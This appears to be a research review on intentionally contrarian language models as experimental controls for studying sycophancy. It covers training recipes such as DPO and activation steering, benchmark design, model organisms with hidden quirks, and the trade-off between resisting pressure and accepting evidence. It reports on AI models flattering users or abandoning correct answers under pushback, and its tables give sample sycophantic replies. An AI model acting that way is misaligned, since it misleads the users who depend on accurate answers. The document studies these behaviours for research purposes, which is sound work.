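# Intentionally Contrarian AI Models as Tools for Studying Deference and Persuasion

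## What is a contrarian model, and why would anyone build one?

A contrarian model is a language model that takes the side opposite to its user's, whether or not the user is right. Researchers build such models, or imitate them with written instructions, mainly to study sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Experimenters can then compare an ordinary assistant with a contrarian model, rather than only with a more sycophantic one.

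To illustrate the differences, suppose a user wrongly writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the assistant to confirm it. Later the user looks it up and writes back with the right answer.

| Model | Reply to "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" | Reply to "I checked, and it's Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "It is! You clearly know your geography." | "Canberra, of course. Well spotted!" |
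| Ordinary | "Easy to mix up, but it's Canberra. Sydney is the largest city." | "That's right, glad we cleared it up." |
| Cold | "No. Canberra." | "Correct." |
| Stubborn | "No, the capital is Canberra." | "Yes. Canberra, as before." |
| Contrarian | "It isn't. The capital is Canberra." | "I wouldn't be so sure. Sydney has the better claim." |

On the false claim, four of the five models give the same answer. A contrarian model would therefore get a perfect score on a test made up only of users' mistakes, so detecting it requires cases where the user is right. The stubborn model does well in this example only because its first answer happened to be correct. It keeps its first answer whatever the user says, so if it had begun with Sydney, it would have stuck with Sydney even after being shown an atlas. A cold model is direct and emotionally neutral, but it isn't trained to disagree.

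Most people would probably want a selective model as an adviser instead of any of these. Such a model resists mere pressure but changes its answer when given good evidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote instructions for a similar "objective" persona. It was to hold its position unless the user brought new evidence or a valid reason, and they state explicitly that it was not a contrarian.

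### Sycophancy, deference and agreeableness

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as a tendency to affirm the user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. Agreement alone does not qualify. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets out three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift compromises independent reasoning or leaves out a correction that was due. A reply can meet all three without containing a false statement, and warmth does not by itself satisfy any of them. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a finding that experts largely recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagree about many other possible examples.

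It helps to distinguish a reply's manner from its substance. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) do this experimentally in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) do it theoretically in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. Isley and colleagues imagine a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. A reply can acknowledge the user's pleasure and still name the poem's flaws. A curt reply, such as "I like the poem," can also be sycophantic. Coldness therefore does not by definition protect against sycophancy, and whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

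Deference is the broader notion: giving weight to what someone else says. Often that is the right thing to do, since a patient who hears a doctor's diagnosis should change their mind. It becomes sycophancy when the weight exceeds the evidence. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, turn this into a number. They estimate the probability *v* that a user's message seems to give to some claim and the probability *c* that the model's reply seems to give to it, and for each claim they fit the line

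logit(*c*) = α + β · logit(*v*),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The score is the average slope β, times 100. Take a claim on which a model sits at 50% when the user does too. If the model scores 20, a user who is 90% sure pulls the reply up to about 61%. At a score of −20 the same user pushes the reply down to about 39%. Botas and colleagues call negative values "counter-deference", and that is where a contrarian model belongs. In August 2026 the flagship models they tested ran from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to +28 (GLM-5.2) in ordinary conversation, so anyone who wants a clearly negative score has to make the model. The score has a blind spot, though. Botas and colleagues screened out messages that contained new evidence, which means that a stubborn model and a selective one would both land near zero.

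Agreeableness is one of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits. Agreeable people are cooperative and trusting, and they avoid conflict. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether agreeableness is linked to sycophancy in language models. They gave 13 small open models 275 written personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, scored each persona with an adapted personality questionnaire, and counted how often the models went along with users' opinions. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users more, with correlations as high as 0.87. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was negative (−0.48). The two traits are therefore related, but making a model less agreeable may not make it less sycophantic.

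### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests paired with good replies. The next stage is preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies and pick the better one, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant toward replies that the reward model scores highly. When raters prefer the reply that agrees with them, as Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found they sometimes do, the reward model learns that preference too.

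Shapira and colleagues work out how biased rewards change a model's replies. In their idealised version of preference training, the probability of each reply is multiplied by a factor proportional to *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β (unrelated to the slope above) is the strength of the training. Suppose a model endorses a false claim in 30% of its replies, and endorsing it earns one unit more reward than correcting it. With β = 1, endorsement rises to about 54%. If the model had started at 1%, the same training would raise endorsement to just under 3%. Biased rewards therefore do the most harm when the model's replies were already divided.

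This standard account may put too much of the blame on preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the copies from just before preference training already had at least 92% of the score of the copies from just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and larger preference-trained models wrote a good part of their instruction data, so human preferences may have influenced them through that data. Even so, anyone who wants to reverse the lean toward agreement should not assume that it all comes from the last stage.

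### Why put an arm on the other side of normal?

The obvious way to study what sycophancy does to people is to give some of them a flattering assistant and others a plain one. Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, with people who had recalled a real conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. This design shows that the choice of assistant has an effect, but it gives much weaker evidence about the cause, because a flattering assistant differs from a plain one in several ways at once.

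*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) shows how sycophancy can bundle agreement with tone. GPT-4 rated a highly sycophantic chatbot above a less sycophantic one on uncritical agreement (4.81 against 2.26), obsequiousness (4.98 against 2.89), and excitement (4.92 against 2.76). Tone can also be mistaken for agreement. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments that told someone they were in the wrong, making the comments more receptive while keeping the verdict. The verdict survived in 97.9% of cases, but standard measures rated the rewrites as substantially more sycophantic.

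In most of the models that Shah and colleagues tested, merely having a persona lowered agreement relative to the plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement fell from 36% with no persona to an average of 5% across all 275 personas, which included mediators.

A contrarian arm helps because rival explanations of a result make different predictions about it. Suppose users trust a flattering assistant more than an ordinary one. If agreement is the cause, trust should drop below the ordinary level when the assistant opposes the user in the same tone. If people just like an assistant with some character, the contrarian should gain trust as well. If warmth is the cause, a cold model that doesn't go out of its way to disagree should lose about as much trust as a contrarian one.

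A second reason is that an ordinary model is not neutral. Naveed and Fain measured how often GPT-5.4-mini sided with users' stated views on one set of two-way questions, where 50% would mean no lean. The model did so 54.8% of the time with the objective persona and 89.5% with the most sycophantic one. With no persona, the figure was 71.7%, almost exactly halfway between the two.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how badly it can mislead to compare a sycophantic chatbot only with an ordinary one. Its 557 participants tried to work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers, starting from 2-4-6, with a chatbot that supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Of the people who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 11.8% of those whose chatbot was told to be enthusiastically validating.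 An experimenter with only those two groups would have concluded that flattery is harmless, or perhaps mildly useful. But the study also tested a chatbot that picked examples to contradict the participant's guess, and 14.1% of its users found the rule. When the examples were chosen without regard to the guess, 29.5% did.

That last figure is also a reason for caution about contrarian models. The chatbot that opposed the user did better than the ordinary one, but the chatbot that ignored the user's guess did about twice as well as the contrarian one. A contrarian model serves as a reference point in an experiment, so it doesn't need to be a good assistant.

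Ibrahim and colleagues have produced the most careful version of the design so far. Their sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants ran on the same model with identical instructions on tone, formatting and style, and differed only in how they treated the user's views. Because the ordinary model already leans toward agreement, they added a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's drafts. Over three weeks of conversations about personal problems, people with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. It therefore seems more likely that challenge lowered people's certainty than that flattery raised it, though the nonsignificant difference could still be a small real one. Without the neutral assistant, the result would have looked like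 an effect of flattery.

### The early case for antagonistic AI

*Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) argues that developers have come to equate a good assistant with a servile one, and that systems which confront, interrupt or criticise might sometimes serve people better. It distinguishes three kinds of antagonism. In the adversarial kind, the system is the user's opponent in a contest that only one side can win; in the argumentative kind, it opposes the user's beliefs, values or ideas; and in the personal kind, it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. A contrarian model needs only the argumentative kind, and it can disagree politely.

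They propose that antagonism might build resilience, provide catharsis, entertain, spur people or groups to grow, prompt self-reflection, strengthen and diversify ideas, and bond people who suffer through it together. The claim about ideas is closest to what later experiments test. It also has a long history in the role of devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church and later some companies appointed to argue against a proposal. One of the three authors kept using their "Debbie Downer" prompt, which tells the model to harshly criticise any idea it is given, for regular brainstorming.

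This is thin evidence, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. They tried hostile prompts on themselves, and in one case Llama-2 replied that quitting smoking was a stupid idea. They then held a two-hour workshop with 17 people recruited through university mailing lists and personal networks, 11 of whom had a background that included computer science. Teams sketched fictional products, such as smart glasses that make cutting remarks about the wearer's clothes and posture. The researchers did not measure whether an antagonistic system helped anyone, and when they asked GPT-4 to be as antagonistic as possible about their draft, the lack of empirical evidence for the benefits was one of its main criticisms. They say the speculative format rules out firm conclusions about impact, call for controlled trials, and attach conditions of consent, context and framing to any real use.

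### What kind of model the evidence comes from

Controlled trials have begun to appear, but few use a model trained to disagree automatically. Most use prompted personas, which are ordinary models given standing instructions, called a system prompt, without changing their weights (the numbers learned in training). Naveed and Fain's personas and Batista and Griffiths's chatbots were made this way. Ibrahim and colleagues created their challenging assistant by inserting a hidden exchange into the conversation, in which a user asks for flaws and contradictions to be pointed out. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) came closer to a true contrarian in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press's *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, one arm used a disagreeable chatbot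 meant to challenge whatever the participant believed about a political issue.

A smaller group of studies does change the weights, but to train a related trait, such as coldness or resistance to false claims. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), an example of the latter, describes training two small models on 1,000 pairs of replies each, in which the better reply corrected a user who was wrong and agreed with a user who was right. The researchers included agreement with correct users to keep the models from becoming contrarian and disagreeing with everything. Studies that deliberately train a contrarian model are the rarest kind. Findings from the other kinds apply to trained contrarians only to the extent that the prompt or related trait is a good proxy for reflexive disagreement.

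## How is a model made contrarian, and what makes the comparison fair?

Researchers have four main ways to push a model toward disagreement. They can request disagreement in a system prompt, fine-tune the model on replies that disagree, train it to prefer those replies over agreeable ones, or change its internal signals while it runs. Each method can also push a model toward agreement, so researchers can use the same method to make both contrarian and agreeable models. The methods differ in cost and in how easily a user can undo them, and some change more than the model's readiness to agree.

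### Writing a system prompt

The cheapest way to make a model contrarian is to add a sentence or two to its prompt, such as "Take the opposite side to any view the user expresses". The only running cost is a slightly longer input with each message. This method also works on commercial models whose weights are secret, which helps explain why most of the evidence comes from prompted personas.

The effect of a prompt ends when the prompt is removed, and often sooner. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 personas, including a sycophantic one and a sarcastic one but not a contrarian one. When they added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the prompted models frequently went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. A participant in an experiment who is tired of being contradicted might well type a similar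 instruction.

Prompts can also fail to have the intended effect. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in the six models they tested. This second prompt would suit a selective arm, since the models still responded to real evidence.

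### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the experimenter collects conversations, writes the reply the model should give in each, and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log *p* over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the target replies, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token. Many researchers save computing power with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

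In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) presented an early fine-tuning method for reducing sycophancy. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then paired each claim with an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it at random. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so the user's opinion didn't help predict it.

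Before training, Wei and colleagues tested each model on the claims without the opinions and removed those it got wrong. If a model can't classify a claim as true or false, the target answer is effectively random to it, and training on that claim may teach it to guess whenever a user states an opinion. The researchers mixed five parts of the remaining data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained for 1,000 steps. This took about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's chips for the smallest model (8 billion parameters) and six hours on 512 chips for the largest (540 billion).

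After training, the models repeated users' opinions less often on questions with no correct answer, by 4.7 to 10 percentage points. Before training, the larger models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when no user endorsed them, but accepted them when a user did. Training almost eliminated those errors. The smallest model, however, agreed with every false sum after training, perhaps because it had never been able to distinguish true claims from false ones and had passed the filter by chance.

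A contrarian version of this recipe would only need to change the target answers so that they always oppose the user's opinion. That rule is probably easier to learn than the original, since the model has to recognise what the user thinks but doesn't need to know whether it is true. Later recipes use more natural material. For example, *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) trains on synthetic dialogues with explanations from a stronger model that was given the correct answers.

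### Direct preference optimisation

Fine-tuning shows the model what to write, but not what to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO, that uses pairs of replies to the same message. For a contrarian, the preferred reply opposes the user and the rejected one agrees. Swapping the labels trains a sycophant. The training minimises

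*L* = −E[ log σ( β log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − β log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ) ]

where:

- *x* is the conversation so far, *y*⁺ the preferred reply and *y*⁻ the rejected one.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training. Their ratio shows how much likelier the reply has become.
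- β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. A smaller β allows more drift.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all pairs.

The formula comes from the same idealised picture of preference training that Shapira and colleagues use, except that the factor multiplying each reply's probability is now proportional to *e*^(*r*/β), so here a large β means weak training. Rafailov and colleagues solve for the reward *r*, which equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the conversation. That term cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. The expression inside σ is therefore the reward gap between the two replies, and σ converts it into the probability that a rater would choose the preferred one. The developer therefore needs no separate reward model and doesn't have to generate new replies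 during training.

At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 0.5. With β = 0.1, a common setting, reaching 0.9 requires the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The change per token is modest, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both replies are 50 tokens long, it's enough for each token of the preferred reply to become about 25% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 20% less likely. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

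The choice of pairs determines what kind of model results. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes two sets of pairs built from simulated dialogues. One rewards only holding firm against misinformation, which is likely to produce something close to a stubborn model. The other also rewards giving way to correct appeals, as a selective model should.

### High and low agreeableness in BIG5-CHAT

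Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, used both fine-tuning and DPO to raise and lower each Big Five trait in models. They started from about 846,000 Facebook posts whose writers had personality scores. For agreeableness, they labeled the top and bottom thirds of the scores "high" and "low" and trained a small model to write in either style. They used this model to influence the word choices of the larger Llama 3 70B as it wrote replies to 10,000 everyday social scenes. Each scene got one highly agreeable reply and one disagreeable one, and the two sets of replies had almost the same average length (56.0 and 56.3 tokens).

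Fine-tuning trained the models on replies at the desired level, while DPO trained them to prefer those replies to ones at the opposite level. Each training run took about 24 hours on four graphics processors. Li and colleagues then gave the models a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. When the aim was low agreeableness, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 with a simple prompt, 1.2 after fine-tuning and 1.0 after DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the prompt did at least as well as training, with a score of 1.5 compared with 1.6 after fine-tuning and 1.8 after DPO. A prompt alone may therefore be enough to make a capable model describe itself as disagreeable.

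These scores are weak evidence of how lasting the training was, because Li and colleagues still named the trait in the trained models' prompts. Low agreeableness is also different from contrarianism. In one scene, a friend says he is happy to have helped and asks how the other person is feeling. The disagreeable reply, which begins "Save it, Sharif. I don't need your sympathy or your help," is hostile, but the friend had made hardly any claim to contradict.

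### A hidden difference between the pairs

One advantage of BIG5-CHAT's method is that the same system wrote both replies in each pair. When different systems write them, the trained model can pick up sycophancy even from neutral data, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on pairs in which a large model had written every preferred reply and a much smaller one every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pushback. The pairs did not visibly teach sycophancy, since the preferred replies endorsed the user's stance about as rarely as the rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%).

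OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pushback 12% of the time before DPO and 35% of the time afterwards. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of writers, the ratio between the writers' own sycophancy rates predicted the result well (R² = 0.76). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't help, which suggests that the signal is spread across many examples. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase.

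Using models of different strengths to write the training replies could easily spoil an experiment on deference. If a strong model writes the contrarian replies and a weaker one writes the agreeable replies, DPO may train some of the strong model's sycophancy into the contrarian model along with the disagreement. Maiya and colleagues' method is open to the same problem, since a larger teacher model wrote the preferred replies in character and the student wrote the rejected ones out of character. The simplest remedy is to have one model write all the replies.

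The finding may also help explain why Yang and colleagues saw preference training increase sycophancy in some comparisons but not others. In a second family of models, Tülu 3, the original preference data came from a varied pool of writers, and sycophancy fell slightly. Sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the replies in that data with ones from their large and small writers.

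### Activation steering

A model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The experimenter feeds in agreeable and disagreeable replies to the same messages, records the activations at one layer, and averages the differences. This average, *v*, is the steering direction. While the model writes, the experimenter adds *v*, multiplied by a number *m*, to the activations at that layer for every new token. A positive *m* pushes the model toward agreement, and a negative *m* pushes it away.

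Steering a model with a vector requires no training and very little data. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes computing a vector for each of 50 behaviours from five prompts that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems, and the effect stops when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

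*Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* reports an early trial from 2023 on Llama 2 7B Chat. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, adding the sycophancy direction made the model call it a great idea, and subtracting it produced polite disagreement. Subtraction sometimes overcorrected and caused factual errors. In one reply the model denied that all positive numbers are positive, although the unsteered model also got that wrong. Very strong steering tended to make replies ungrammatical and repetitive.

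Maiya and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. In two of their three models, steered personas were much more robust than prompted ones to instructions to stop role-playing, but they did poorly in the third. Fine-tuned personas were the most robust on average. A language model judge also rated the fully trained personas more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

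Even a trained model can slip out of its persona. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style and the trained model continued from there. A classifier's score for recognising the persona in the continuation ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 out of 1 for models trained with DPO alone. The range rose to 0.86 to 0.95 after further fine-tuning on text in which the model described itself and talked to itself in character. This extra stage may be worthwhile for a contrarian model that has to stay in character through weeks of conversation.

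### One set of conversations, four arms

The cleanest way to compare agreeable, cold, stubborn and contrarian models is to have a single writer model produce four versions of every reply in one set of conversations. The table below shows one such conversation, about a trip from London to Edinburgh. The third column continues the conversation in the first, after the user has learned something new.

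| Arm | "I think we should take the train." | "I think we should take the plane." | "The line is closed, so now I think we should take the plane." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | "Nice idea, and I'd take the train." | "Nice idea, and I'd take the plane." | "Nice idea, and I'd take the plane." |
| Cold | "The train is the better option here." | "The train is the better option here." | "The plane is the better option here." |
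| Stubborn | "Nice idea, and I'd take the train." | "Nice idea, but I'd take the train." | "Nice idea, but I'd take the train." |
| Contrarian | "Nice idea, but I'd take the plane." | "Nice idea, but I'd take the train." | "Nice idea, but I'd take the train." |

All twelve replies are seven words long. In the first two columns, each would continue with the same sentence giving the travel times by rail and air. In the third, each would add that replacement buses stretch the rail journey to seven hours. The agreeable and contrarian arms use the same tone and differ only in their verdict. The cold arm gives the verdict an ordinary model might give, but in a different tone.

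The stubborn and contrarian models respond the same way in the second and third columns but differently in the first. If the training data contained only conversations like those in the second and third columns, a model could fit the data by learning either rule, and the experimenter wouldn't know which it had learned. Adding a version of each conversation with the user's opinion reversed also keeps the contrarian model from simply learning to favor planes.

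The example uses a matter of judgment so that the facts can be held equal across arms. That would be impossible if a user correctly said that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because a contrarian would have to say something false to disagree. Factual questions still belong in the tests, but in those the contrarian's errors are part of the treatment.

The four models should then start from the same base model and train for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate and other settings. A fifth model, trained on ordinary replies by the same writer, would show what fine-tuning does by itself. The closest existing study is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). It trained warm and cold models on the same conversations with the same settings, rewriting the style of each reply while keeping its content.

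### Checking the trained models

Equal training data doesn't guarantee models that are equal in every other way. Before using them in an experiment, researchers need to run at least these checks:

- General capability. If training has made the contrarian worse at reasoning, people may distrust it for that and not for its disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their warm models on broad knowledge and on mathematics. Most held steady, but the smallest lost 8.6 percentage points on the knowledge test.
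- Reply length. Models trained on replies of equal length may still write more or less than one another in use. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals. Adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect of warmth on errors only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points.
- Refusals. A model may start to refuse harmful requests more or less often, and it may also refuse harmless ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained Llama 3.1 70B only to resist persuasion, which is one way to make a stubborn model. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to an average of 44%, partly because some training runs produced a model that wouldn't answer questions.
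- Disagreement in substance. The tester can present each question twice with the user's opinion reversed, extract only the final verdict, and count how often it opposes the user. A model that merely sounds disagreeable gives the same verdict both times. A contrarian changes its verdict so as to oppose each opinion. Personality questionnaires can't settle this, and neither can ratings of tone.
- Repeated training. The 44% that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report is an average over three runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation was 28 points. A researcher who trained only one such model could have drawn almost any conclusion about stubbornness and accuracy.

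### The Model Organism Lottery

A contrarian that passes all these checks is still the product of one training recipe. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the recipe matters. They trained 61 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a trait so that researchers can study it, from two base models of about a billion parameters each. Every organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

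Szablewski and colleagues instilled the quirks in seven ways. Six came from using three methods, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data: fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on documents that mention the quirk, and direct preference optimization (DPO). The seventh worked the quirk into the preference data from the base model's original training. They also trained 96 "students" on conversations written by models that already showed a quirk. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models displayed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of a reference model.

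They measured how easily four tools for reading a model's internal signals could reveal the quirk. Models that behaved almost identically gave very different results. The ranking of the training methods varied by quirk and sometimes between the two base models, though the seventh method usually produced one of the hardest quirks to find. One tool, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, was right 41% of the time on average for the directly trained models and 16% for students of trained models. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. Rewriting the training data for the submarine quirk by a different process made that quirk harder to find, even though the behaviour was equally strong.

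The order of the training examples made little difference for the cake quirk, the only one for which they tried reshuffling. The reshuffled models were similar in how readable their quirk was. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' runs varied widely, but on a different measure, which was whether the stubborn models would answer at all. Training a model to resist persuasion may also be less stable than training it on a fact about cakes.

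For contrarian models, the warning applies most directly to claims about what happens inside them. Researchers might find a clear "disagreement direction" in a contrarian made by fine-tuning but not in one made by DPO that contradicts users just as often. Szablewski and colleagues didn't study disagreement, and their models were tiny, so it is uncertain how far the warning extends to behaviour. But there is reason to take it seriously there too, because Blank and colleagues found that the same preferred replies produced much more sycophancy through DPO than through fine-tuning.

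Prompted contrarians may also be more likely than trained ones to argue when the user has expressed no view, and participants could find them tiresome for that reason alone. Some of the prompted models that Szablewski and colleagues used as teachers displayed their quirk in up to 12.5% of unrelated conversations, compared with an average of 0.14% for the directly trained models. To guard against this problem, an experimenter can build the contrarian in at least two ways, match how often the versions disagree, and check whether people respond to them the same way.

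## Does a model that defers less also learn less from good evidence?

Often it does, at least in the small open models that researchers have studied most closely. Training a model to hold firm when a user merely insists has repeatedly made it less likely to accept a correction from a reference note. Some methods have improved both behaviours, so the loss isn't inevitable, but a test that counts only how often a model gives in won't detect it. The experiments so far have trained, prompted or altered ordinary models to resist users, so their results apply most directly to stubborn models. None of them used contrarian models.

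### Yielding and updating

A model can change its answer because the user insisted or because the user supplied a reason. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure these separately. They let the model answer each question alone, sort the questions by whether the answer was right, and calculate two rates:

Unsupported yielding = (right answers abandoned under empty pushback) ÷ (all answers that were right at first)

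Rational updating = (wrong answers corrected after good evidence) ÷ (all answers that were wrong at first)

Most earlier work reports only the yielding rate and calls it the sycophancy rate.

An imaginary model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A user objects to each of the 70 right answers without giving a reason, and shows the model good evidence against each of the 30 wrong ones. In a separate test on all 100 questions, the user states the right answer, without evidence, before the model answers. Four idealised versions of the model would score as follows.

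| Version | Right answers abandoned under empty pushback | Wrong answers corrected after good evidence | Right answers when the user states the right one at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 70 of 70 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 100 of 100 |
| Stubborn | 0 of 70 (0%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 70 of 100 |
| Contrarian | 0 of 70 (0%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0 of 100 |
| Selective | 0 of 70 (0%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 70 of 100 |

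The stubborn, contrarian and selective versions all have a yielding rate of zero, so a sycophancy score alone can't distinguish them. The evidence test separates the selective version from the other two, but only the test with a user who is right from the start separates the contrarian version from the stubborn one. The selective version scores 70 on that test because a bare statement isn't evidence, although a real model might do better if the statement prompted it to check its work.

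After the pushback and the evidence, the sycophantic version has 30 right answers, the stubborn and contrarian versions each have 70, and the selective version has all 100.

### Scores that reward stubbornness

Some benchmarks would rank the selective version below the stubborn one. SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025) challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. Changes from wrong to right are labelled "progressive" and changes from right to wrong "regressive", but both count toward the overall sycophancy rate, as *FIGS* (2026) points out. In the illustration, that method would give the selective version a rate of 30% and the stubborn and contrarian versions 0%. According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval found an overall rate near 58%, and most of the changes it counted as sycophancy were from wrong answers to right ones.

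The progressive and regressive labels describe only the direction of a change, while the yielding and updating rates also depend on what the user supplied. If a wrong answer becomes right after a bare "are you sure?", the change is progressive, but it isn't rational updating because the user gave no evidence. Yang and colleagues, who use the same two labels, also include a case where the user backs a wrong answer with an invented citation. A model that changes its answer in that case is responding to apparent evidence, even though the evidence is false. Ma and colleagues don't test false evidence.

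Longer conversations alone don't solve the problem. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, assigned models a side on a debate topic and had a user object four times in identical words, without giving a reason. They scored each model by how many of the five turns it lasted before abandoning its side. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 4.97 and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.83. The researchers left out counterarguments to separate conformity from responses to reasoning. But a purely stubborn model would get the top score, so the score can't show whether o3-mini would have changed its position for a good argument.

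### Training models to resist pressure

Ma and colleagues tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B) on four sets of questions: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (little-known people, places and works), EX-FEVER (claims to label true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). The user applied pressure by naming a wrong answer and asking whether the model was sure. The user supplied evidence by passing on a short reference note, or, in a variant, by presenting the same note as a personal opinion beginning "I think".

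Before training, Qwen3 abandoned 17% of its right answers under pressure, and the other three models abandoned 50% to 74%. The reference notes led the models to correct 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. When the user offered the same notes as opinions, the models corrected 40% to 56%.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on pairs built from each model's own earlier behaviour. One set rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, another rewarded accepting good evidence, and a joint set combined the two.

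The clearest conflict appeared in Llama 3.1 on EX-FEVER. Training it only to resist pressure lowered its yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating rate also fell, by 53.7 points for reference notes and 48.9 points for the same notes presented as user opinions. The untrained model updated about 80% and 56% of the time in those two conditions on a separate batch of EX-FEVER questions, so the training eliminated most of its updating. Its accuracy without any feedback also fell by 7.1 points. Joint training avoided nearly all of these losses. It still lowered yielding by 26.4 points, while updating rose by 0.9 points for reference notes and 9.7 points for user opinions.

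Training against pressure alone reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, at least one of the two updating rates also fell, leaving three improvements without a trade-off. Joint training produced nine such improvements. These counts somewhat overstate the conflict, because any decline in an updating rate, however small, counts as a trade-off. For example, Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA is counted as a trade-off because one updating rate fell by 3 points, although the other rose slightly and yielding fell by 26.6 points.

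A model can also improve on both measures without joint training. On PopQA, training against pressure alone cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and raised both of its updating rates by about 10 points. Training a model only to accept evidence can also make it yield more to pressure. When Ma and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 only for accepting evidence, its updating from reference notes on AQuA rose by 15 points and its yielding rose by 11.7.

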